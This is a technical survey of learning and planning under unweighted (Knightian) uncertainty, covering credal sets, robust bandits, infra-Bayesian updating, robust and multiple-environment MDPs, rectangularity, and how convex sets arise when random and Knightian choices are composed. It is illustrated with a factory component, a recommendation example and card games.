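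Suppose each user truly has a 1/3 probability of liking the film. Out of every three users, about one likes it and two don't, and the probability of those results is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. But with hindsight one can pick a pattern in which the probability of liking the film is 1 for each user who liked it and 3/5 for each user who didn't. The same results then have probability 1 × 2/5 × 2/5, or 0.16. This advantage is 8% for every three users, and it compounds to more than 2,000 to 1 after 300 users. With enough data, any fixed likelihood threshold will therefore exclude the truth.

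This mistake leads Netflix to make a worse recommendation. A strong recommendation has a payoff of 2 if the user likes the film and −1 otherwise, while a mild one has a payoff of 1/2 if the user likes it and 0 otherwise. Before seeing any data, Netflix would choose the mild one by maximin. After discarding the true model, it believes that each user likes the film with probability at least 3/5, so it switches to the strong one. The switch lowers the true expected payoff from 1/6 to 0.

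Cheng proves that whenever the true process lies outside the hull of the models that remain, there is a choice between a gamble and a fixed payment for which using the data is worse than ignoring them. This cannot happen if the true process is in the hull, which fits the earlier result that a set and its hull lead to the same maximin decision.

Cheng's remedy is to compare averages instead of likelihoods. It keeps a process if the average of its probabilities over the sample is close to the observed frequency. In the Netflix example, any pattern of 3/5 and 1 averages at least 3/5, so a frequency near 1/3 rules out all the patterns and keeps the true process. For the component, a frequency near one half would rule out every model on the list "A or B", and the engineer would know that something was wrong.

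Keeping the true model still doesn't guarantee better decisions. Cheng proves that it does when the options are all bets on the same gamble, differing only in size and in a fixed payment added to each. Suppose instead that including the film earns Netflix 1 if a user likes it and −1 if not, while removing it earns 0 if the user would have liked it and 1 if not. If every user in fact likes the film with probability 3/5, the data correctly rule out a probability of 1/3. The worst-case payoff of including the film then rises to 0.2, while that of removing it is 0, since the next users might all be certain to like it. So Netflix includes the film and earns 0.2 on average, but it would have earned 0.4 by removing it as it originally chose to.

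### Learning while acting

In the examples so far, someone collects data and then decides. In a *bandit problem*, a learner has to do both at once, by repeatedly choosing among options, called arms, and learning from the results.

In the *robust bandit* introduced earlier, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm, and an adversary picks from the true hypothesis's set in each round. The *value* of a hypothesis is the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees under it. Kosoy and Pathak define the regret over T rounds as T times the value of the true hypothesis, minus the learner's expected total reward. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average expected reward approaches or exceeds the value of the true hypothesis.

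Suppose the two arms are the bets from the engineer's earlier menu, one paying 1 for a fault and the other paying 1 for no fault. If A and B are separate hypotheses, each has a value of 0.9, because under each one bet wins 90% of the time. If the engineer merges them into a single hypothesis that allows any fault probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in each round, either bet may win only 10% of the time, so the value falls to 0.1. Choosing the bet at random doesn't help, because the adversary chooses the fault probability after seeing the arm.

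A learner can have no regret against the merged hypothesis and still earn only 0.1 per round. If A and B are kept separate, the engineer can do much better by betting on whichever result has been more common so far and tossing a coin if there is a tie. The expected loss relative to someone who knows the line is 0.4 in the first round, 0.08 in each of the next two and about 0.02 in each of the two after that. The total never exceeds 0.63, however long the series. Over 1,000 rounds, this policy therefore earns at least 899 on average, while the merged hypothesis guarantees only 100.

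The mixtures don't cause this difference either, because Gelb's argument for assuming convexity holds for policies over a whole series. The guarantee disappears only when merging also lets the line change between rounds.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

An engineer who plans to follow the majority can still do worse by reconsidering the plan after each result. In the earlier case of one test followed by a bet on a second part, betting on the same result again is worth 0.82 under both models. If the first part is faulty, the generalized Bayes rule leaves the bounds for the second unchanged. A bet on a fault then has a worst case of 0.1, and maximin recommends tossing a coin between the two bets, for a guaranteed 0.5.

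Infra-Bayesian updating, which Aryal and colleagues implement, avoids this reversal by keeping two extra numbers for each model. The *scale* is the probability of the observation under the model. The *offset* is the model's expected reward from the branches that did not happen.

After a fault, the scale is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. If the first part had been sound, the engineer would have bet on no fault. Under A, the first part had probability 0.9 of being sound and the bet would then have won with probability 0.9, so the offset is 0.81. Under B, both probabilities are 0.1, so the offset is 0.01. The score of each option is its expected reward times the scale, plus the offset.

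| Bet on the second part | Score under A | Score under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| No fault | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fair coin between the bets | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The engineer now follows the original plan. A fault was improbable under A, so the choice of bet has little effect on the score under A but a large effect under B. The observation has changed the decision, even though the engineer has not ruled out either model or assigned them prior weights.

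Unlike the generalized Bayes rule, this method requires knowing the rewards and what the agent would have done in the other branches, because the offset depends on both. An engineer with a different goal would therefore need different offsets. The computation is otherwise simple, because the update is linear and so creates no new extreme points. Aryal and colleagues' agent, which stores only extreme points, never has to store more of them after an observation.

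### How fast a learner can be

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* gives a general method for learning with set-valued hypotheses. The method works like a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions fall outside what that hypothesis allows. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth can't grow. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor can't keep winning, so the predictions mostly stay close to what the hypothesis allows.

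With probability at least 1 − δ, the accumulated error against a true hypothesis is at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of hypotheses and the error is a squared distance between distributions. For δ = 0.01, the bound is 6.4 with three hypotheses and only 11.0 with 300, so keeping hypotheses separate requires little extra data.

When a hypothesis is a set of distributions rather than a single one, it can be true and still leave a learner's predictions too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis requires only that an arm's average reward be at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is too high, but it is consistent with the hypothesis, so nothing in the hypothesis corrects it. The market therefore includes a pessimistic trader who profits whenever predicted rewards are too high.

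A hypothesis counts as true whenever nature stays within its sets, so more than one can be true. A learner with low regret against all the hypotheses earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. The engineer can therefore list A, B and the merged hypothesis. If one line makes all the parts, the average reward approaches 0.9. If the lines change, the merged hypothesis still guarantees about 0.1. Listing all three seems better than choosing between a sharp list that might be wrong and a broad set from which the learner learns nothing.

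How fast regret grows depends on the benchmark. Much of the work on adversarial learning compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* cites a family of problems with many steps per episode in which this regret must grow exponentially with episode length. If the learner is compared with the guaranteed value instead, regret in such problems can grow roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, although the algorithm that achieves this isn't computationally efficient.

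Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a more limited case, in which arms and outcomes are points in balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the expected outcome. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on √T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret bound of T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then found the √T bound.

The algorithm keeps a record of the kinds of outcome the adversary has produced, and picks the arm that looks best if the adversary is limited to those. If the results depart far enough from the record, it extends the record and chooses again, which happens only about log T times. It doesn't need to identify the true hypothesis or learn about moves the adversary doesn't use.

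Small changes to the setting make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, or the arms form a polytope, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak prove this by encoding the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The simplex result is worrying because distributions over finitely many outcomes naturally form a simplex. When there are only a few arms, as with the engineer's two bets, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits is efficient and has regret of order √T.

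Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's constructions, each hypothesis is that all pairs of points in a particular group of k points in a network are linked, while other pairs may or may not be. In each round, the learner guesses a group and earns the fraction of pairs in that group that are linked. Planning is easy because anyone who knows the true hypothesis can guess its group.

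Suppose the adversary shows the same network every round. That network is consistent with every fully linked group of k points in it, so the observations don't favour any of them. A learner with low regret would have to find such a group without help, which is NP-hard. The difficulty is computational, because the number of groups is exponential in k, too many to check one by one.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

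Aryal and colleagues first checked that their agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent when it has no unweighted uncertainty. The two agents' results were identical on all four two-armed bandits.

In the next experiment, the agent deliberately doesn't learn. One arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities again in each round. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4, even if the first arm has paid more for a long time. This is sensible if the mechanism might lower the first arm's probability later. If the probabilities were constant, it would be the same failure to learn that a step-by-step summary causes for the component.

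A third experiment combines both kinds of uncertainty. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but no probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that start with a probability that the world is risky.

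| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, this barely reduced the catastrophe rate, which was still 64.5%.

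The infra-Bayesian agent avoids disaster without needing the right prior, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The regrets in the table fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. With those numbers, a Bayesian agent would avoid the higher-reward arm if it gave a risky world a probability above 4%. The agent that failed had a prior of 1% when 99% of worlds were risky, and a Bayesian agent that started at 50% would also have avoided that arm.

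Regret in safe worlds is also close to the maximum. A median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in about 99 of 100 rounds. It learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because that arm would be the trapped one in a risky world. Avoiding the arm also prevented the agent from making the observations that could have shown that the world was safe.

Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and problems where its actions don't change the state of the world. Even with these restrictions, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, unlike that of the learners with √T bounds.

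## Sequential decisions with one fixed but unknown model

When actions change the state of the world, an agent has to weigh an action's immediate reward against its effect on later rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has finitely many states and actions, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each step can bring a reward, and a discount factor γ below 1 gives a reward n steps ahead a weight of γⁿ. A strategy, or policy, specifies what to do after every possible history and may randomize.

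The first example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) has the same structure as the engineer's two bets. One action leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability p and otherwise to a bad state, worth 0. The other action swaps these probabilities, and both states lead back to the start. If p is the fault probability, the first action is a bet on a fault and the second is a bet on no fault. An engineer who knows p can make the same bet every time. An engineer who knows only that p is 0.1 or 0.9 throughout needs to remember past results, because they show which bet is better.

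A *multiple-environment MDP* is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, one of which is true for the whole run. The agent sees the state but not which MDP is true. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced the model with the example of a treatment that has to work for two populations of patients whom doctors can't tell apart in advance, though the treatment can depend on how the patient reacts. The value of a strategy is its probability of success in the worst environment, and the value of the problem is the least upper bound of the values of all strategies.

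### Two card games

*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the model with a game. A dealer removes one card from a deck of 52. At each step the player can either look at the top card, which the dealer then shuffles back into the deck, or name the missing card and end the game. There are 52 environments, one for each card that could be missing.

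The player can win with probability 1 by drawing until 51 different cards have appeared and then naming the remaining one. This takes about 230 draws on average.

Now suppose the dealer can change the missing card before every step. The draws then give no evidence about which card will be missing when the player guesses. The player can still win with probability 1/52 by naming a card at random, but no strategy guarantees more, because the dealer can remove the card the player is least likely to name. If the dealer can also change the card after hearing the guess, the player never wins.

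Randomizing over models that stay fixed for the whole run does not cause this drop. If the dealer picks the missing card at random at the start and then leaves it out, the original strategy still wins with probability 1. More generally, *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) proves that the value of a multiple-environment MDP equals the lowest value that any prior over the environments gives an agent who plans with that prior.

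In their example, a deck contains two types of card, one twice as common as the other, and the player must guess which is more common after one draw. Naming the type drawn wins with probability 2/3 for either deck, and 2/3 is also the best win probability achievable under an even prior over the two decks.

The least favourable prior need not be even. Suppose the first type makes up 3/5 of one deck and 1/4 of the other. The player's best strategy is to guess the first deck after drawing the first type. After drawing the second type, the player should guess the second deck with probability 20/23 and the first with probability 3/23. This wins with probability 15/23, about 0.65, for either deck. The prior that gives the same value assigns probability 15/23 to the first deck. (Bordais and Raskin print a value of 2/3 and a prior of 5/6, which don't fit these proportions.)

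Chatterjee and colleagues contrast the missing-card game with one in which the dealer adds a second copy of one card and the player must name the duplicate. The player can win with probability close to 1 by drawing many times and naming the most frequent card. About 2,700 draws reduce the chance of a mistake below 1%. The value is therefore 1, but no strategy attains it, because a player who never guesses loses, and any guess could be wrong in some environment, since any sequence of draws that is possible with one duplicate is also possible with another.

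Identifying the component's production line is like finding the duplicate card because no finite number of tests can rule out A or B, though a few can make one of them very unlikely. A missing card is easier to identify because each new card that appears rules out one environment.

### Why planners let the model change

The main attraction of a step-by-step summary is that it allows a planner to work backwards. Suppose each state s has its own set P_s of possible transition probabilities, and an adversary picks from that set on every visit. The highest reward the agent can guarantee from s, written u(s), then satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*

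u(s) = max over φ of min over p in P_s of E[r + γu(s′)],

where φ is the agent's distribution over actions, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. If the minimum or maximum doesn't exist, the greatest lower or least upper bound replaces it. A planner can start with any guess for u and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the numbers settle. Each calculation concerns one state and one step, and the resulting plan depends only on the current state.

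The inner minimum is a lower expectation, so replacing P_s with its convex hull doesn't change the answer. This is convenient for computation, but we can't tell from the answer whether P_s included mixtures of the listed transition probabilities.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) uses this kind of recursion to design controllers for systems with continuous states. It divides the state space into regions and treats each region as one state. Each pair of region and action has a set of possible transition probabilities, because the exact position within the region is unknown. The adversary chooses from this set anew at each step. Letting the choice change is reasonable here because the system can enter the same region at a different point each time.

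Step-by-step summaries can still differ in how tight they are. In one example, probability bounds on individual regions allow a model that never enters either of two regions, although the real system enters one of them with probability at least 1/5. A bound on the combined probability of the two regions excludes that model. It describes each step more precisely and doesn't require the adversary to remember earlier choices.

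The second attraction is *dynamic consistency*, meaning that a plan chosen at the outset remains best as observations arrive. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) credits Epstein and Schneider with introducing rectangularity, a restriction on sets of models that guarantees dynamic consistency. One makes a set rectangular by freely combining the possible probabilities for the next observation with the possible models of what follows. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) uses this construction to find the smallest rectangular set that contains a given set.

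The component example shows that consistency can require giving up the better plan. In the earlier case of one test followed by a bet on a second part, the better plan was to bet on the same result again, but the generalized Bayes rule led the engineer to abandon it for a coin toss. The smallest rectangular set also contains models in which the line changes after the first test. In the worst of these, betting on the same result wins with probability only 0.1, so the engineer plans from the start to toss the coin and has no reason to reconsider.

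*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) points out that enlarging a set in this way leaves the updated sets unchanged. For the component, only the initial assessment changes, dropping from 0.82 to 0.1 for the better plan. Infra-Bayesian updating resolves the same conflict by keeping the better plan and changing the update instead.

### What rectangularity discards

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of transition probabilities *S-rectangular* if the adversary can choose separately for each state, with each choice fixing the probabilities for all actions in that state. The set is *SA-rectangular* if the adversary can choose separately for each state-action pair. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains the difference in terms of timing. An S-rectangular adversary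 commits before seeing the action, while an SA-rectangular adversary can choose after seeing it.

Suppose the engineer tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on a fault or on no fault. With an S-rectangular set, the same fault probability applies to both bets, so the engineer wins half the time. An SA-rectangular adversary, like the one in the robust bandit, can choose a different fault probability for each bet, so the engineer wins only 10% of the time.

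In an inventory example from Wang and colleagues, a shop orders stock each day without knowing the distribution of demand. An S-rectangular adversary can make demand depend on the current stock but not on the order. An SA-rectangular adversary can also make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, which is implausible if customers can't see the order.

S-rectangularity still discards connections between states. Suppose a machine relies first on a pump and later on a valve, both from the same production line, either A or B. For each line, the probability that exactly one of the two parts is faulty is 0.18. If the adversary can choose the line separately in the pump state and the valve state, this probability can reach 0.82.

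Independence between periods is not enough to make a set of distributions rectangular. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) studies demand that is independent from one period to the next but has an uncertain distribution. The worst distribution for the second period must be the same whatever demand was in the first, whereas a rectangular set allows it to depend on first-period demand.

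The missing-card game shows the losses in order.

| What the dealer can choose separately | Connection lost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the start | None | 1 |
| A missing card for each step | Between the draws and the guess | 1/52 |
| A missing card for each step and each possible guess | Also between one guess and another | 0 |

Forcing the dealer to make permanent choices doesn't help the player in the last row. For each possible guess, the dealer can decide at the start that some other card will be missing if the player makes that guess. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result by Iyengar that fixed and changing models have the same value when the set is SA-rectangular and the agent observes the state. The agent then needs no memory, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choices. The step-by-step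 summary therefore loses nothing for a problem that really is SA-rectangular.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, the dynamic programming recursion works only for S-rectangular and SA-rectangular uncertainty sets. If it does work for some other set, there is a rectangular set that gives each policy the same value as the original set does. Grand-Clément's lecture notes derive similar results in two ways, one by requiring a Bellman equation that holds for all rewards and the other by requiring a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state.

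### When backward recursion gives the wrong value

Rectangularity isn't always sufficient either. In the missing-card game, suppose each drawn card is merely displayed before play returns to the start. Then only the start state is uncertain, so the 52 environments form an S-rectangular set. With almost no discounting, the player's value against a fixed missing card is close to 1, but the robust Bellman equation gives at most 1/52.

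The error occurs because the equation cannot exclude mixtures of transition probabilities. One such mixture gives every card probability 1/52 at each draw and every guess a 1/52 chance of being right. If these probabilities held throughout the game, the draws would be useless and 1/52 would be the correct value. This would be the case if the dealer picked the missing card at random before every step. If the dealer instead picks it at random once, at the start, the result is a mixture of whole-run models, and the player can still identify the card.

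Taking the convex hull of the whole-run models therefore doesn't change the best guaranteed value, but taking the convex hull of the transition probabilities can make learning impossible, even if those probabilities then stay fixed.

Wang and colleagues work out when the recursion is correct by varying what the agent and the adversary can base their choices on. Each can use the full history, only the current state and time, or only the current state. An adversary that uses only the current state has one fixed set of transition probabilities.

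| Adversary's set | Agent | When the recursion can fail |
|---|---|---|
| SA-rectangular | Randomized or deterministic | Never |
| S-rectangular and convex | Randomized | Never, if the set is also closed |
| S-rectangular and nonconvex | Randomized | The adversary's choice is fixed, and the agent can use the history or the time |
| S-rectangular, convex or not | Deterministic | The agent can use more information than the adversary |

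Their main counterexample is an extreme version of the engineer's bets. One action always leads to a good state, worth 1, and the other to a bad state, worth −1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The robust Bellman equation gives a value of 0. An agent who tries one action at random and then always uses the better one has an expected reward of 0 on the first try and 1 on each later try. The discounted total is γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 3.8 when γ is 0.9.

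The agent can sometimes exploit a fixed adversary just by keeping track of the time step. Another example has a starting state, an absorbing state worth 3 in total, an absorbing state worth nothing, and a discount factor of 0.8.

| Action | Under the first model | Under the second model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Stay at the start | Half a chance each of the good and bad states |
| Second | Half a chance each of the start and the good state | Half a chance each of the start and the bad state |

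The recursion gives a value of 1, which the agent can guarantee by choosing the first action with probability 3/4 at every step. But the agent can guarantee 1.2 by taking the first action once, then the second action once, and then randomizing as before if still at the start. Under the second model, the first action ends the game immediately with a good outcome. Under the first model, it only delays the second action by one step. An adversary who could change models between those steps would use the second model when the agent takes the second action.

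The last row of the table has a different explanation. An agent who isn't allowed to randomize may still be able to use random events in the environment in place of a coin flip. Wang and colleagues describe a system that first moves to one of two otherwise identical states with equal probability. The agent remembers which state it was and uses that to choose between the two bets. An adversary who can't see that history doesn't know which bet is coming, so the expected reward is 0. The recursion gives a negative value because it lets the adversary respond to the bet.

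For fixed models that the recursion cannot handle, Wang and colleagues propose an explore-then-exploit strategy. The agent tries every action in every state several times, estimates the transition probabilities, and then plans as if the estimates were exact. If exploration lasts 1/√(1−γ) steps, the loss per step relative to the best strategy approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9999, for example, the agent explores for 100 steps, while rewards matter over a horizon of about 10,000 steps.

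The guarantee assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under every model. This rules out irreversible mistakes, which are often the main concern in safety work. It also rules out the card games, where an agent that explored at random would soon guess wrong and lose. In those games, the agent has to learn by drawing cards and delay its guess, which is irreversible.

### The cost of keeping the alternatives

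A strategy that must work in several environments can be much more complicated than a strategy for a known MDP, which needs neither memory nor randomization. In an example from Raskin and Sankur, one action reaches the target only in the first environment and another only in the second. The only way to succeed with probability 1/2 in both environments is to choose each action with probability 1/2.

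The best strategy may also need unlimited memory. Suppose the engineer tests parts from one line until a random signal stops the tests, and then has to name the line. The best rule compares the number of faults with the number of sound parts. The difference can become arbitrarily large, so no fixed amount of memory can always store it. Raskin and Sankur prove that in a closely related game, an infinite-memory strategy is optimal and no finite-memory strategy does as well.

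Raskin and Sankur show that if success probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 are possible in two environments, finite memory is still enough to reach at least 1 − ε. Memory on the order of log(1/ε)/η² is sufficient, where η is the smallest positive difference between corresponding transition probabilities. This bound is low for A and B, where η is 0.8, but 6,400 times as high for two lines with fault probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51.

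The computational results cover *parity objectives*, a general class of goals about what happens infinitely often, which includes reaching a target and avoiding a dangerous state. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether the value is 1 is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. If the number of environments is fixed, the problem takes only polynomial time. Deterministic strategies are enough to achieve values arbitrarily close to 1, though they may need exponential memory.

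Values below 1 are harder to handle. Approximating them is NP-hard even when there are only two environments and the only cycles are states that loop back to themselves. Chatterjee and colleagues' approximation algorithm uses memory that is double exponential in the size of the input. Bordais and Raskin reduce this to exponential memory, and to polynomial memory if the input writes each probability in unary rather than binary.

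Their algorithm starts with a prior over the environments and updates it after each informative transition. After enough of these transitions, at least one environment is very likely to have almost no weight, so the algorithm drops it and continues with the rest. Dropping an environment with weight ε changes the value by at most ε. To find the worst-case value, the algorithm repeats this for a fine grid of priors and takes the lowest result.

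These problems are computationally hard, but less so than the corresponding problems for *partially observable MDPs* (POMDPs), in which the agent receives only limited information about the state. For POMDPs, no algorithm can decide in general whether the value of a parity objective is 1, or approximate the value. Multiple-environment MDPs are more manageable because the hidden environment never changes. Once the agent has identified it, what remains is an ordinary MDP.

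### Hidden states as well as a hidden model

The environment and the current state can both be hidden. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) handles this by adding the environment to the state, so the adversary chooses only the starting state.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the number of steps is fixed, computing the value is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. The result relies on the fact that a guarantee for n environments never needs a mixture of more than n deterministic policies. Each policy has n expected payoffs, one for each environment, so it can be represented as a point in n-dimensional space. Randomizing between policies gives a weighted average of their points, and matching any guarantee takes at most n points.

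One of their examples has two possible starting states and four actions. Each of the first two actions is best for a different state, and randomizing equally between them guarantees 0.5. Randomizing equally between the other two guarantees 0.75, although neither is best for either state. As with the engineer's safe payment, an option that nobody would choose after learning the model can be useful to someone who doesn't know it.

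Bovy and colleagues use the term *stickiness* for how long the adversary's choices last. In their example, a delivery drone drifts with an unknown probability. If a dented blade causes the drift, that probability is fixed, so the adversary's choice has full stickiness. If wind causes it, the probability can change at each step, so the choice has zero stickiness. Stickiness can also be intermediate, as when a city tries out several positions for its drone monitors before making one permanent.

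With hidden states, stickiness can matter even for SA-rectangular sets. In an example from Bovy and colleagues, the value is 66⅔ when the adversary's choice is fixed and 65½ when it can change. Iyengar's result doesn't apply because an agent with limited observations generally needs memory, and the adversary can then gain by responding to earlier observations.

The order of moves can make a larger difference. In another of their examples, where the agent does see the state, the value is 150 if the adversary chooses first and 30 if it chooses after the agent. The engineer's two bets would give the same values with a prize of 300, because choosing between them by coin toss wins half the time if the fault probability is set before the toss but only 10% of the time if the adversary sets it afterwards. A planner who reports only that the fault probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 leaves out the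 order of moves, which can change the guarantee fivefold.

### When the pessimistic plan is good enough

An adversary who may change the model can also leave it unchanged, so the step-by-step value is never higher than the true value for a fixed model. A plan that meets a safety requirement against the changing adversary also meets it in every environment on the list, so the planner can use it without further analysis.

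If no plan passes that test, the planner can solve each environment separately as if it were known. The lowest of the resulting values is an upper bound on what any single strategy can guarantee, so if it is below the requirement, no acceptable strategy exists. The planner needs the more computationally demanding multiple-environment analysis only when the requirement lies between the two bounds, as in the missing-card game, where they are 1/52 and 1.

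Suppose an engineer must identify the line that made a batch and may be wrong at most 1% of the time. Testing five parts and going with the majority meets this limit, because it is wrong about 0.9% of the time under both A and B. If the line can change between parts, the earlier tests don't show which line will make the next part, and the engineer can't guarantee to name that line correctly more than half the time. A planner using the step-by-step summary would therefore reject a safe procedure. Similarly, a doctor might reject a treatment that starts with a trial dose, because the summary allows the patient to switch populations after the trial. Raskin and Sankur call guarantees of this kind "overly pessimistic", and Brice and colleagues make the same criticism of stepwise changes.

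The changing adversary is a better choice when the environment changes. Wang and colleagues recommend it for demand that varies from day to day. For environments with hidden variables, or competitors who react to the agent, they suggest an adversary who can also use the history. One of their examples is a bidding agent that trains in one kind of advertising auction and then faces strategic competitors in another. If the agent treats those competitors as one fixed environment, it could rely on behaviour that they will soon change.

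Assuming a fixed model without good evidence can be more dangerous than excessive caution. In the missing-card game, the strategy that wins with probability 1 when the missing card is fixed loses every time if the dealer secretly changes that card once, after the player has seen 51 different cards.

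## Composing models without confusing separate choices

In the card game, the missing card is the only unknown. A model of a factory or a vehicle contains many unknowns. Different people may have built different parts of the model, and whoever joins those parts has to decide which unknowns are the same. For instance, separate sets of models for a pump and a valve don't record that the same production line made both.

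Joining parts of a model also makes it hard to keep a set nonconvex. If an engineer starts with the set {A, B} and combines steps by the ordinary rules, the set soon includes the mixtures of A and B as well.

### How the mixtures get in

A *Knightian choice* is a choice made by the world to which nobody assigns probabilities, such as the supplier's choice of line. Write "x or y" for a Knightian choice between x and y, and x +_p y for a random choice that gives x with probability p and y otherwise. Varacca and Winskel (2006), in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, show that two rules are enough to force convexity:

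- x +_p x = x, so a coin toss between identical things changes nothing.
- x +_p (y or z) = (x +_p y) or (x +_p z), so it makes no difference whether the world chooses before or after the coin lands.

Applying the first rule to "x or y" as a whole, then the second rule, and then the first again gives

x or y = (x or y) +_p (x or y) = x or y or (x +_p y) or (y +_p x).

Since p can be any probability, "x or y" already includes every mixture of x and y.

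Suppose the engineer tosses a fair coin before the component arrives and ignores the result. By the first rule, the toss changes nothing. By the second, we can treat the supplier as choosing the line after the toss, and the supplier could then use line A on heads and line B on tails. The fault probability would be 0.5, so 0.5 belongs on the list.

For this component, the second rule is the doubtful one, because the supplier chose the line without seeing any coin. The rule better suits an opponent who responds to events. But it is a standard axiom, and *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (2018) uses rules of this kind to characterize the convex sets with finitely many corners.

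### Why plain lists don't compose

Rejecting the argument and keeping plain lists of models causes a problem, as an example from Varacca and Winskel shows. In a version adapted to the component, we toss a fair coin, erase the result, and then let the supplier choose line A or B.

If the engineer joins the first two steps first, the coin's result drops out, and the supplier's choice gives the list {0.1, 0.9}. If the engineer joins the last two steps first, the resulting block has the list {0.1, 0.9} after either heads or tails. Joining this block to the coin then means picking one entry for heads and one for tails, and because these can differ, the list becomes {0.1, 0.5, 0.9}. The answer therefore depends on which steps are joined first, even though the steps and their order are the same.

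With convex sets, both ways of grouping the steps give the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) uses convex sets for this reason in a programming language with both random and Knightian choices.

No cleverer way of joining plain lists would help, as Varacca and Winskel prove with an argument they credit to Gordon Plotkin. Suppose a fair coin selects one of two suppliers. One supplier then makes a Knightian choice between lines a and b, and the other between lines c and d. The question is which distributions over the four lines belong on the combined list.

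- Suppose a and c use old machines while b and d use new ones. Either supplier then chooses between old and new, so the coin is irrelevant, and the list should contain only "certainly old" and "certainly new". Every distribution on it must therefore use only a and c, or only b and d.
- Suppose also that a and d are in the north while b and c are in the south. By the same reasoning, every distribution must use only a and d, or only b and c.

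Each distribution must therefore assign probability 1 to a single line. But the coin gives each supplier probability 1/2, so no distribution can do this. No joining rule can pass all of these checks, which require only that the rule treat an irrelevant coin as irrelevant and give consistent answers when someone groups the outcomes.

### Giving up a different rule

Varacca and Winskel keep plain lists by dropping the rule that x +_p x = x. They replace distributions with *indexed valuations*, which list each path to an outcome separately. An outcome that follows from both heads and tails has two entries of 1/2, which differ from a single entry of 1. In the three-step example, the erased coin still leaves two entries, and the supplier can choose a line for each. Both groupings therefore allow fault probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. "A or B" without a coin remains a list of two.

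Varacca and Winskel choose which rule to drop using a 1957 theorem by Gautam. Under this theorem, a rule for single items carries over to sets of items, combined item by item, exactly when no variable occurs more than once on either side. The rule x +_p x = x has x twice on its left side, so it does not carry over. *Monads and Distributive Laws in Substructural Contexts* (2026) has since recovered indexed valuations, and the way they combine with sets, from a more general construction.

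The disadvantage is that an irrelevant coin toss now makes a difference, so an engineer can't simply delete a useless step from a model. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) also finds indexed valuations difficult to work with, because two of them count as equal when they differ only in how their entries are labelled.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how Knightian choices are resolved. Varacca and Winskel prove that indexed valuations describe a scheduler that resolves each Knightian choice deterministically, possibly using the full history so far. Convex sets describe a scheduler that can also randomize.

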